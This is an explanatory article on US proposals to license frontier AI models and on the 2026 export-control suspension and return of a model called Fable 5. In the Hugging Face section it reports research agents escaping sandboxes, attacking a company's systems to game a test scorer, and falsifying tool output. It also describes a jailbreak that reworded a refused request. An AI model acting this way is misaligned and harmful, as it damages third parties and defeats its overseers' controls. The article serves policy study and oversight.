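# Licensing frontier AI models and regulator approval to return a suspended model to service

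## What a license, a suspension and a return to service are

A license for an AI model is government permission that a company needs before it can release the model or, in some proposals, before it can develop it. The debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A suspension temporarily withdraws a model from its users, and a return to service makes it available again, whether unchanged, repaired or under new limits. The United States has suspended one commercial frontier model so far. It suspended Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and then let it return.

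Lawmakers need a definition that a court can apply, so many of them define frontier models by the amount of computing used to train them. The July 2026 text of one House bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026), sets the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes any later training by the developer, so a model stays above the threshold when its developer retrains it to repair it.

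### Who decides today

Formally, the developer decides when to release a frontier model. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 did not change that. It told officials to design a voluntary framework under which a company may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as quoted in Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. The White House finished the framework in August but had not published it as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

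In September the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord with Trump on AI safety. The accord is also voluntary and relies largely on internal and external auditors, AP noted in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The signatories have since agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, Reuters reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. None of these commitments gives a government official a say in whether a model is released.

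In practice, the government's role is less clear. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun to dictate which companies and agencies could use the newest models, and that it had asked OpenAI to restrict access to GPT-5.6 (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, reposted by ChinaTechNews). A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. Both accounts can be true, since an administration can pressure a company without statutory authority. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act, a Senate bill that would require approval before release, as "in effect formalizing" what the administration already does. That overstates the law, because a company that refused such a request would break no licensing rule, but it is a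 fair warning against saying simply that developers decide alone.

A license would turn the request into a legal condition. A developer may now release a model if the government says nothing, but under a license it would have to wait for approval. Releasing a model without approval would be an offense, however well the model behaved.

### The company, the model or the use

A government can license a company, an individual model or a use of a model, and proposals called licensing differ considerably on which.

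Proposals to license AI companies usually follow the way banks are licensed. In October 2026, Rep. Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, released a framework under which Congress would have to authorize any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, while a new federal authority would charter smaller ones. Charters would need reapproval every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The framework, which she has not yet introduced as a bill, would also require separate federal approval of high-risk systems, so it would license both companies and models.

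A license for a model covers one product. The company may operate and sell its older models, but it may not release the new one until a regulator has cleared it. The MONITOR Act uses this type of license.

A use license permits a model to be used for a particular purpose. The same model might need no license to draft letters but need one before a hospital let it set drug doses or a utility let it run a substation. The main frontier bills before Congress in December 2026 focus on models and do not take this approach. The arrangement that CNBC described in July is related to use licensing, because the government influenced who could have a model.

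Whether a license covers a company, a model or a single use determines how much a suspension stops. A regulator that withdraws a company's charter halts everything the company sells, including models nobody has complained about, so it may hesitate to act. If it suspends one model, customers can switch to an older model or a competitor's. If it suspends one use, most customers will notice nothing. That is enough when the fault is confined to that use, but it helps little when the fault lies in the model.

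### Permission beforehand and orders afterwards

Premarket approval is a license for one product that a regulator grants only after reviewing evidence about it. New drugs need this approval in the United States. A stop order is a government or court order suspending or restricting a model that needed no permission to be released.

Premarket approval and a stop order differ most obviously in timing, but who bears the burden of proof matters at least as much. Under premarket approval, the company must show that the model is safe and can't release it if the evidence is thin. Under a stop order, the government usually has to show that the model is dangerous, so the model stays on sale without strong evidence against it. In the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a developer that received a stop order could ask for a quick hearing at which the Secretary of Commerce "bears the burden of justifying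 the order", according to Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

A statute's default rule determines what happens if the regulator has not decided by its deadline, and it can reverse the effect of everything else in the statute. The American AI Security Act, a House bill of November 2026 that MeriTalk described in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency before release. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more. If it did not finish in time, the developer could release the model. Under a strict drug-style license, the developer would have to wait for a decision. Delays at an understaffed agency would therefore do a company little harm under the House bill but could ruin it under the license.

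Licensing and suspension start to look alike once a government has suspended a model, because the model then needs permission to return to the market. A stop order with no expiry date and no right to a hearing works like a license requirement for that model, even in a country that has refused to license AI models. Licensing rules can also govern a return to service. The American AI Security Act would require a review after any substantial modification, which would probably include retraining a model to fix a fault. The retrained model would then go through the same review as a new one, while the old model with a new filter might not need a review.

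### What a model can do and what it does

Regulators may suspend a model for a dangerous capability or a behavioral failure, and how it can return to service depends on which it was. A dangerous capability is something the model can do if a user asks for it and the safeguards fail, such as finding an unknown flaw in widely used software. A behavioral failure occurs when the model itself acts in a forbidden way, such as deceiving its developer or exceeding its authorized task. A model can have a dangerous capability without a behavioral failure, for example if it is highly skilled at hacking but does it only when told to.

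Reviews under the American AI Security Act would check for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The FRONTIER Act counts some model behavior as a reportable incident in its own right. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the bill's four triggers for a "critical safety incident" require no harm. One is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to elicit such deception. Another is loss of control of the model.

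An ability generally stays in the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Developers mostly deal with it by adding safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests, monitoring, and a short list of approved customers. The case for returning the model to service then depends on those safeguards, and a regulator would want to know how often jailbreaks, prompts that get past them, still work.

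A behavior looks easier to fix because further training can change how a model acts, but finding nothing when testing the retrained model doesn't show that the tendency is gone. It may survive and appear only in circumstances the tests did not reproduce, or the training may have taught the model to behave well when it detects a test. The regulator who must approve the model's release has only the test result to go on, and that result is the same in each case.

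### The Hugging Face break-in

The failure that moved lawmakers in the summer of 2026 was in how AI models behaved. In July, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software. Each agent, meaning a copy of a model that works through a task with software tools, was supposed to stay alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI had left off the safeguards that protect its commercial models to measure the models' raw ability. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never meant to release.

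The agents persisted at tasks that may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves. On July 8, agents turned a shared server for software packages into a message board. They reached the open internet through flaws in the same server, and between July 11 and 13 they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took credentials, some private data and four private code repositories.

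OpenAI gave transcripts to two outside groups, METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep them under control. METR (2026) reported that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated used the message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), Redwood's summary of the joint work, reported that about 700 joined the attack. The most common reason the agents gave in their written reasoning was to find out how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Many had already obtained the answers by cheating and expected the scorer to reject them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for cheating, so the campaign earned them no extra points.

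Not every agent took part. OpenAI found some that read the message board, described the activity as unethical in their reasoning and left it alone. A behavioral failure therefore occurs at some rate, which depends on the setup the model runs in. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. That is reassuring about the product, but a regulator would have to decide whether it was clearing the weights alone or the weights together with the instructions and software around them.

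The hundredfold figure also comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood took no payment, but their agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards and its planned repairs from the investigation. In more than 96 transcripts, over 7% of those they studied, agents had deliberately falsified the output of a software tool. These were crude trials that a reader would easily notice, and Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Still, a regulator reviewing a suspended model would depend on similar logs, which is some reason for care in treating them as evidence.

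OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on July 21. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, reports that Reps. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill two days later to let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. The bill might not have applied to the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it covers systems a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The attack began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

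### From the trigger to the return

Any suspension that ends in a return to service has four stages: a trigger, an order, evidence of repair and the lifting of the order. OpenAI went through all four that summer with its own staff in every role, and its technical report on the incident is detailed enough to show where each stage can go wrong.

The trigger is the finding that starts the process. It may concern an ability, a behavior or an actual harm, and somebody has to notice it and judge it serious. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. The alert that led to a shutdown came on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

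A suspension order specifies what must stop, for whom and for how long. OpenAI suspended a research model in steps. On July 20 it blocked ExploitGym from running. By July 23 it believed it had shut down all work with the model's family, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives. On July 29 it found one more version from the same family still running and shut that down too. If a developer can lose track of a copy on its own machines, a regulator that suspends a model will need a way to check that the company has complied.

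Evidence that a model has been repaired has to address the fault itself. On July 4 the agents' traffic knocked out OpenAI's package server, and over the next two days the company removed a shared credential from new workloads and blocked the known weak points. It resumed its cyber tests on July 7, and the next day agents found another way to leave messages on the same server. OpenAI's mistake was to fix specific weaknesses without addressing the behavior that led agents to find new ones, partly because the leaders handling the response did not yet understand what the message board meant. After the July attack it looked for different evidence, keeping its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to examine how models behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

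Whoever lifts the order accepts the evidence and is responsible for the decision. OpenAI now restarts models one workload at a time, with limited network access and added monitoring, and has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Its own default rule for the most severe alerts is that responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

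The research model had no customers, so nobody outside OpenAI was waiting for it, but the developer of a commercial model loses revenue every day the model is off the market. The developer also usually holds most of the evidence about the fault, while the officials who can lift the suspension order may never have written down what would satisfy them.

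## How Washington suspended Claude Fable 5 and let it return

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to stop providing it to foreigners. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the model off for everyone. Lutnick withdrew the order on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to service the next day. Congress had passed no law for taking an AI model off the market, and Lutnick relied on export control law, which governs what American companies send abroad.

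### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program. Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The most important of these are classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only the safeguards kept that ability from the public, so a way around them could be serious.

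The release came a week after President Trump's executive order of June 2. The order planned a voluntary framework for early government access and told agencies to develop classified benchmarks for frontier models, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Agencies had until August to set up a formal process for assessing what models could do in cyberattacks, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, so in June they were still working without one. The government nevertheless told Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test case, according to several people who spoke to Fox Business for *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

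Anthropic appears to have cooperated. In a Reuters report published by Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said it had tested Fable 5 with the government before release and received approval to deploy it. If that is right, the government cleared the model and then stopped it within days, and taking part in the voluntary process gave Anthropic little protection.

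The government's view changed after Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, reported that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the order followed within about a day, Rasser writes.

The two sides disagree about what happened in between. David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, wrote on X that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything.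 The accounts are partly compatible, since Anthropic may have been willing to repair the model but unwilling to withdraw it because of a phone call.

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. Anthropic wrote that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those it employed. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failure to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users and left its older models running.

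On paper, Americans could still use Fable 5. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew Anthropic could comply only by shutting the model down, and used export law to block it for everyone. Events before the letter support that reading. An administration official told Axios that the government first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and sent the letter when that failed (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

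### How an export rule became a stop order

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations, which require a license for some exports but not for most. BIS can quickly add a requirement by sending a company an "is informed" letter, a private written notice that it now needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. BIS does not have to publish a draft or invite comments first. It has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

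Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited for the Anthropic letter. The first is a regulation, section 744.22, that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that provision before.

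The letter applied to foreign persons inside the United States through the "deemed exports" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's home country. Showing controlled source code to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco, for example, counts as sending it to Canada. Lutnick applied the license requirement to foreign persons everywhere, so Anthropic needed government permission before providing the model to foreign customers abroad or in Ohio, or to foreign members of its own staff.

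The main legal doubt is whether using Fable 5 involves a "release" of technology. Users send text to Anthropic's servers and receive text back, but never see the model's weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS said in 2016 that "potential access" to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, took a similar view of remote access to software, and companies have relied on them widely, according to Mayer Brown.

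The House also seems to have thought that BIS lacked this power. In January it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the House saw a need for the bill because export controls had not traditionally covered online software services.

Commerce could reply that access to a model is as good as possession because of distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of copying its models this way. But a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, and the rule on deemed exports still excludes object code. Harvard Law Review questions why the possibility of laborious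 copying should count for models when it does not count for software.

The other reply treats the model's answers as the export. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and Rozenshtein suggests that instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. Answers do reach the user, so this argument avoids the problem with "release". But it fits the letter badly, because Lutnick named the two models and did not mention particular answers or which controlled items they would help someone build.

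Commerce has a stronger case for controlling the weights, which are plainly technology. A control on the weights alone would not have affected ordinary customers, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. It would have restricted the company's foreign researchers, some of whom Anthropic might have needed to repair the safeguards. The order's worldwide reach is also hard to reconcile with section 744.22, which concerns particular countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the public record gives officials some basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it calls it unprecedented to require a license for every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

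### What the government was worried about

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Other officials talked mostly about the jailbreak. Sacks described it as a bypass that made a cyberweapon available to people who should not have it. He said the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic patched the flaw.

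A person familiar with the matter told Semafor that the White House had acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. An official told Axios that the model needed to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

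The reason for the suspension determines what would justify a return. Anthropic could address the jailbreak with a patch and the fear of Chinese access with a stricter customer list. If the government was waiting to secure its own computers, no evidence from Anthropic about Fable 5 would have been enough. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It therefore had to learn the conditions for return by negotiating.

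Some observers suspected that the June order was retaliation. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had put the company on a national security blacklist earlier in the year. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities, according to Rozenshtein. Sacks denied any connection. The motive is hard to establish from outside, but Rasser argues that it need not be settled. He says that even if the government's technical case was sound, it should have tested Amazon's claim through a standard process instead of taking one company's word over another's.

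### What the jailbreak did

A jailbreak, rather than the model's own behavior, triggered the suspension. Officials worried about a dangerous capability whose safeguard had at least partly failed. They did not publicly complain that Fable 5 had deceived Anthropic or exceeded its task.

Amazon's researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. In its statement on the day of the shutdown, Anthropic described the demonstration as finding a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and did not mention the exploit. It included the exploit in its account of June 30.

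Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity firm Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her, and said that Anthropic was not paying her. Willison (2026) quotes her account from The Atlantic. The testers gave Fable 5 deliberately insecure code. It refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code", and they then took further steps by hand. Moussouris thought the model was "working as intended" for cyberdefense. Programmers need to be able to ask for repairs, but attackers can also learn from them, because a corrected program shows where the old one was weak. A classifier therefore cannot easily allow such requests from programmers without sometimes helping attackers.

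Anthropic also ran the same tasks on weaker models and reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of Mythos 5's special hacking abilities.

This comparison is persuasive about the particular flaws in the report. If Haiku 4.5 can write the same exploit, suspending Fable 5 does not keep it from anyone. But the comparison is weaker evidence about the technique. The other models could have matched Fable 5 because the test problems were easy, and the same prompts might have unlocked more on harder ones. Ruling that out would require trying the technique on problems that Mythos 5 can solve and the weaker models cannot. Anthropic may have done so, but its published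 comparison does not include such a test.

Administration officials gave Fox Business a much more alarming account, saying that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. This contradicts Anthropic's account. On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. The letter is some evidence that the flaw was minor, though most of the signers had probably not studied the report. In late July, Rasser wrote that it was still unclear whether any third party had validated Amazon's claims.

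The parties also had no common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed one with four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's comparison holds, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion. It might score higher on the last, since asking a model to fix code is not an obscure trick.

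The fault was in a safeguard, so Anthropic could repair it without changing the underlying model's behavior. The Fable 5 case is good evidence of how an administration suspends a model and bargains over its return when it has no procedure for either, but it offers almost no evidence about whether officials could tell that a behavioral failure had been fixed.

### Mythos 5 first, then Fable 5

Anthropic's senior technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on June 15, along with the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. The two sides talked almost every day, and Lutnick held regular calls with the company. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide it to more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US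 companies* (2026) reported. The institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own could use it too.

This makes sense if the worry was about who had the model. Lutnick attached a list of approved organizations to his letter, and such a list serves much of the same purpose as classifiers on a public product. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these partners but reserved the right to change the list at any time and to adjust the license requirements if circumstances changed. Axios, which saw the letter, could not tell how Anthropic had addressed the jailbreak concerns. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

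Fable 5 could not return through a list because it was meant for general use. Instead, Anthropic worked closely with the government and trained a new classifier to block the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops that technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The company acknowledged that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

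The 99% figure is Anthropic's own and covers only the technique that Amazon described, so it does not show how well the classifier would stop a different prompt with the same aim. Developers may not be able to promise more than that. Anthropic believes that no company can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks, and it warned on June 12 that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, agrees that perfect resistance is unattainable for now. A regulator that accepts this needs to decide what failure rate is tolerable, and for which kinds of request, but Commerce announced no such rate.

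The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, examined the safeguards. Anthropic writes that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new versions and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". The public has learned of this verdict from Anthropic, whose product was under review. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, it is unclear why the model had to be suspended. If CAISI changed its mind during the talks, its reasons would be useful to the next developer in the same position.

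Along with the repair, Anthropic committed to give government testers earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, notify officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse, set up teams and provide computing power for joint research, and work toward a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry. Some of this continues work it was already doing. Most of it concerns future models and does not show whether the fault in Fable 5 was gone. Yet Lutnick had cited Anthropic's promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" when he let Mythos 5 return, so cooperation seems to have counted in the company's favor alongside the technical evidence.

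Lutnick announced on June 30 that BIS had evaluated the risks of diversion "now presented" by the two models and had withdrawn the controls. He added that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The word "approve" is hard to reconcile with the order Trump had signed four weeks earlier, which disclaimed any preclearance requirement. Fox Business could not establish which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide on July 1.

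### Who decided, and under what rule

On June 18, while the model was still down, four members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order. They were Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin. The Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) reproduces the questions. The members asked about the order's legal authority and factual basis, who had done the technical evaluations, and whether unrestricted models had similar abilities. They also asked whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem before the order.

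Four of the questions were about returning the model to service. The members asked what criteria Commerce would use to rescind the license requirement, restore public access or grant a license, and requested a timeline for the last two decisions. They also asked "who in the administration decides whether access can be restored". They requested a response by June 26.

Commerce does not appear to have published one. Even *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis by Harris and Cho written for Congress and reposted in October, says only that the department "reportedly" imposed the controls. Lutnick made the decisions, since he signed the order and the partial exemption and announced the withdrawal himself. The criteria are still unknown. The phrase "diversion risks" describes a concern, but a developer could not tell from it what evidence to bring.

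In July, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the order at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing. S&P Global (2026) reported his testimony. When asked about Jassy's contact with the White House, Kessler said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. When pressed on who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI and said the government makes independent assessments.

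Kessler also confirmed that no interagency review had taken place. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export license applications, but he said that "is informed" letters do not require their formal approval. That is a reasonable account of how BIS normally uses such letters, though it does not fully answer the House members, who had asked about the other legal ground, the power over emerging technologies. They read the 2018 act as requiring an interagency process and public notice before Commerce controls a technology under it.

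Kessler's account also implies that suspending the model was easier than licensing it. BIS could impose the license requirement on its own, but a license application would normally have gone to three other departments. Lutnick avoided that route by exempting some users and then withdrawing the letter. This was quicker for Anthropic, but it left the company dependent on the official who had issued the order. He had no deadline, and the model would have stayed off the market if he had done nothing.

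At the hearing, Rep. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they do not follow the pathway in the June 2 executive order. Early access remains legally voluntary, but after this exchange, developers that decline it will likely consider the risk of getting a letter like the one Anthropic received.

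A court might have limited that threat. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order. It argued that the order exceeded every authority the government could cite. It also argued that Commerce could not regulate AI this way because of the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for executive decisions of great importance. According to Rasser, Legion also told the court that losing the model was making its business less viable.

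Legion's law firm reported in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. As a result, no court ruled on whether using a model is an export. A suspension of a few weeks will often end before a judge can decide the case, so the next developer to receive such a letter may have to comply under the same unsettled law.

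## US Senate proposals to license models before release

Since 2023, senators from both parties have proposed requiring an independent body's approval before anyone releases an AI system capable of mass harm. Supporters argue that a company judges its own model while competitors are trying to beat it to market, and that other people would bear most of the harm if the model helped someone make a biological weapon. A mistake can also be permanent, because once a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and no later order can recall the copies. Supporters therefore want the check to come before release, as it does for new drugs, and think voluntary certification is unlikely to be enough.

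The Fable 5 case gives this position mixed support. Under a licensing law, Anthropic could have known in advance who would decide and by what test. But a license might not have prevented the problem, since the government had reportedly cleared the model before Amazon found the jailbreak. An agency that had licensed the model on the same evidence would still have had to decide whether to suspend it and when to let it return. The Senate proposals cover release in much more detail than suspension or return.

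### Altman's agency and the Blumenthal-Hawley framework

In the best-known early call for licensing, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023, that he would set up an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and let it revoke those licenses, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. He also proposed independent audits and tests that a model would have to pass before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet. The agency could be American or global, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023).

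Altman based his threshold on a system's capabilities, which indicate its danger better than computing power does but are harder to measure before training. His word "effort" could mean a single model or a company's whole program, and withdrawing a license for a whole program would stop far more work. The law firm Pillsbury understood the witnesses to mean that the agency would license each AI program that met safety requirements and could later revoke the license. Altman did not explain how a developer could get a license back.

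Two years later he asked senators for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". Fortune (2025) described this testimony as "worlds away" from his 2023 appearance.

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, led the subcommittee that heard Altman in 2023. In September of that year they released a short framework for legislation. Under the framework, an independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. The senators gave no numerical threshold. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* praised the plan but argued that any bill based on it would need specific criteria for which systems require a license.

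This license is closer to a bank charter than to premarket approval. To hold one, a company would have to register information about its models and maintain programs for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident reporting. The oversight body could audit applicants, but the senators did not require it to examine each model or set a passing score. A company with good procedures could therefore keep its license and still release a bad model.

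The framework has no deadline for decisions and no rules for revoking a license or applying again. The "safety brakes" it calls for are a notice that AI is making a decision and a right to have a person review it. Companies would report serious incidents, and the public could look them up in a database, but the senators did not specify what the oversight body should do about a model after an incident. Enforcement would come from the oversight body, possibly state attorneys general, and lawsuits by people harmed by a system.

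Blumenthal and Hawley also recommended export controls, separate from licensing, to keep advanced models from China, Russia and other adversaries. Lutnick's June 2026 letter to Anthropic combined the two.

### The Romney framework

In April 2024 four other senators proposed a narrower license. They were Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King. They wanted to stop foreign adversaries and other bad actors from misusing AI to cause widespread harm, and Romney hoped to do it "without hampering American innovation", according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* from Senator Reed's office. The government would look only at biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers.

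The *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024, archived by AGORA) would cover models that are trained with more than 10^26 operations and are either general-purpose or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power would have to report big purchases and vet their customers. Developers would have to notify the government before starting a training run, then have the finished model evaluated and get a license before releasing it.

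The four senators proposed a true license for models, with tiers. A low-risk model might get permission for open release, while a riskier one might be limited to vetted customers or restricted public use. Tiers would also allow a suspended model to return to limited service. When Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for a list of approved institutions in June 2026, he in effect created a tier that no statute had defined. The senators did not say whether the government could move a model to a stricter tier after release, or how a developer could ask for a looser one.

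The framework leaves the choice of regulator open. The options are the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or an interagency body modeled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for security risks. The framework sets no deadline for a decision, no penalty for releasing a model without a license, and no procedure for revoking a license.

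The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, praised the framework but objected to its scope. Its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) argued that the senators had covered misuse but not the difficulty of controlling increasingly autonomous systems, which could cause a catastrophe even in the hands of well-meaning people. The Hugging Face break-in two years later, which OpenAI did not intend, supports the objection. An evaluation limited to the four dangers could have found that the agents could hack, but it would not have been designed to test whether they would attack a target nobody had assigned.

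### The Romney bill's route back

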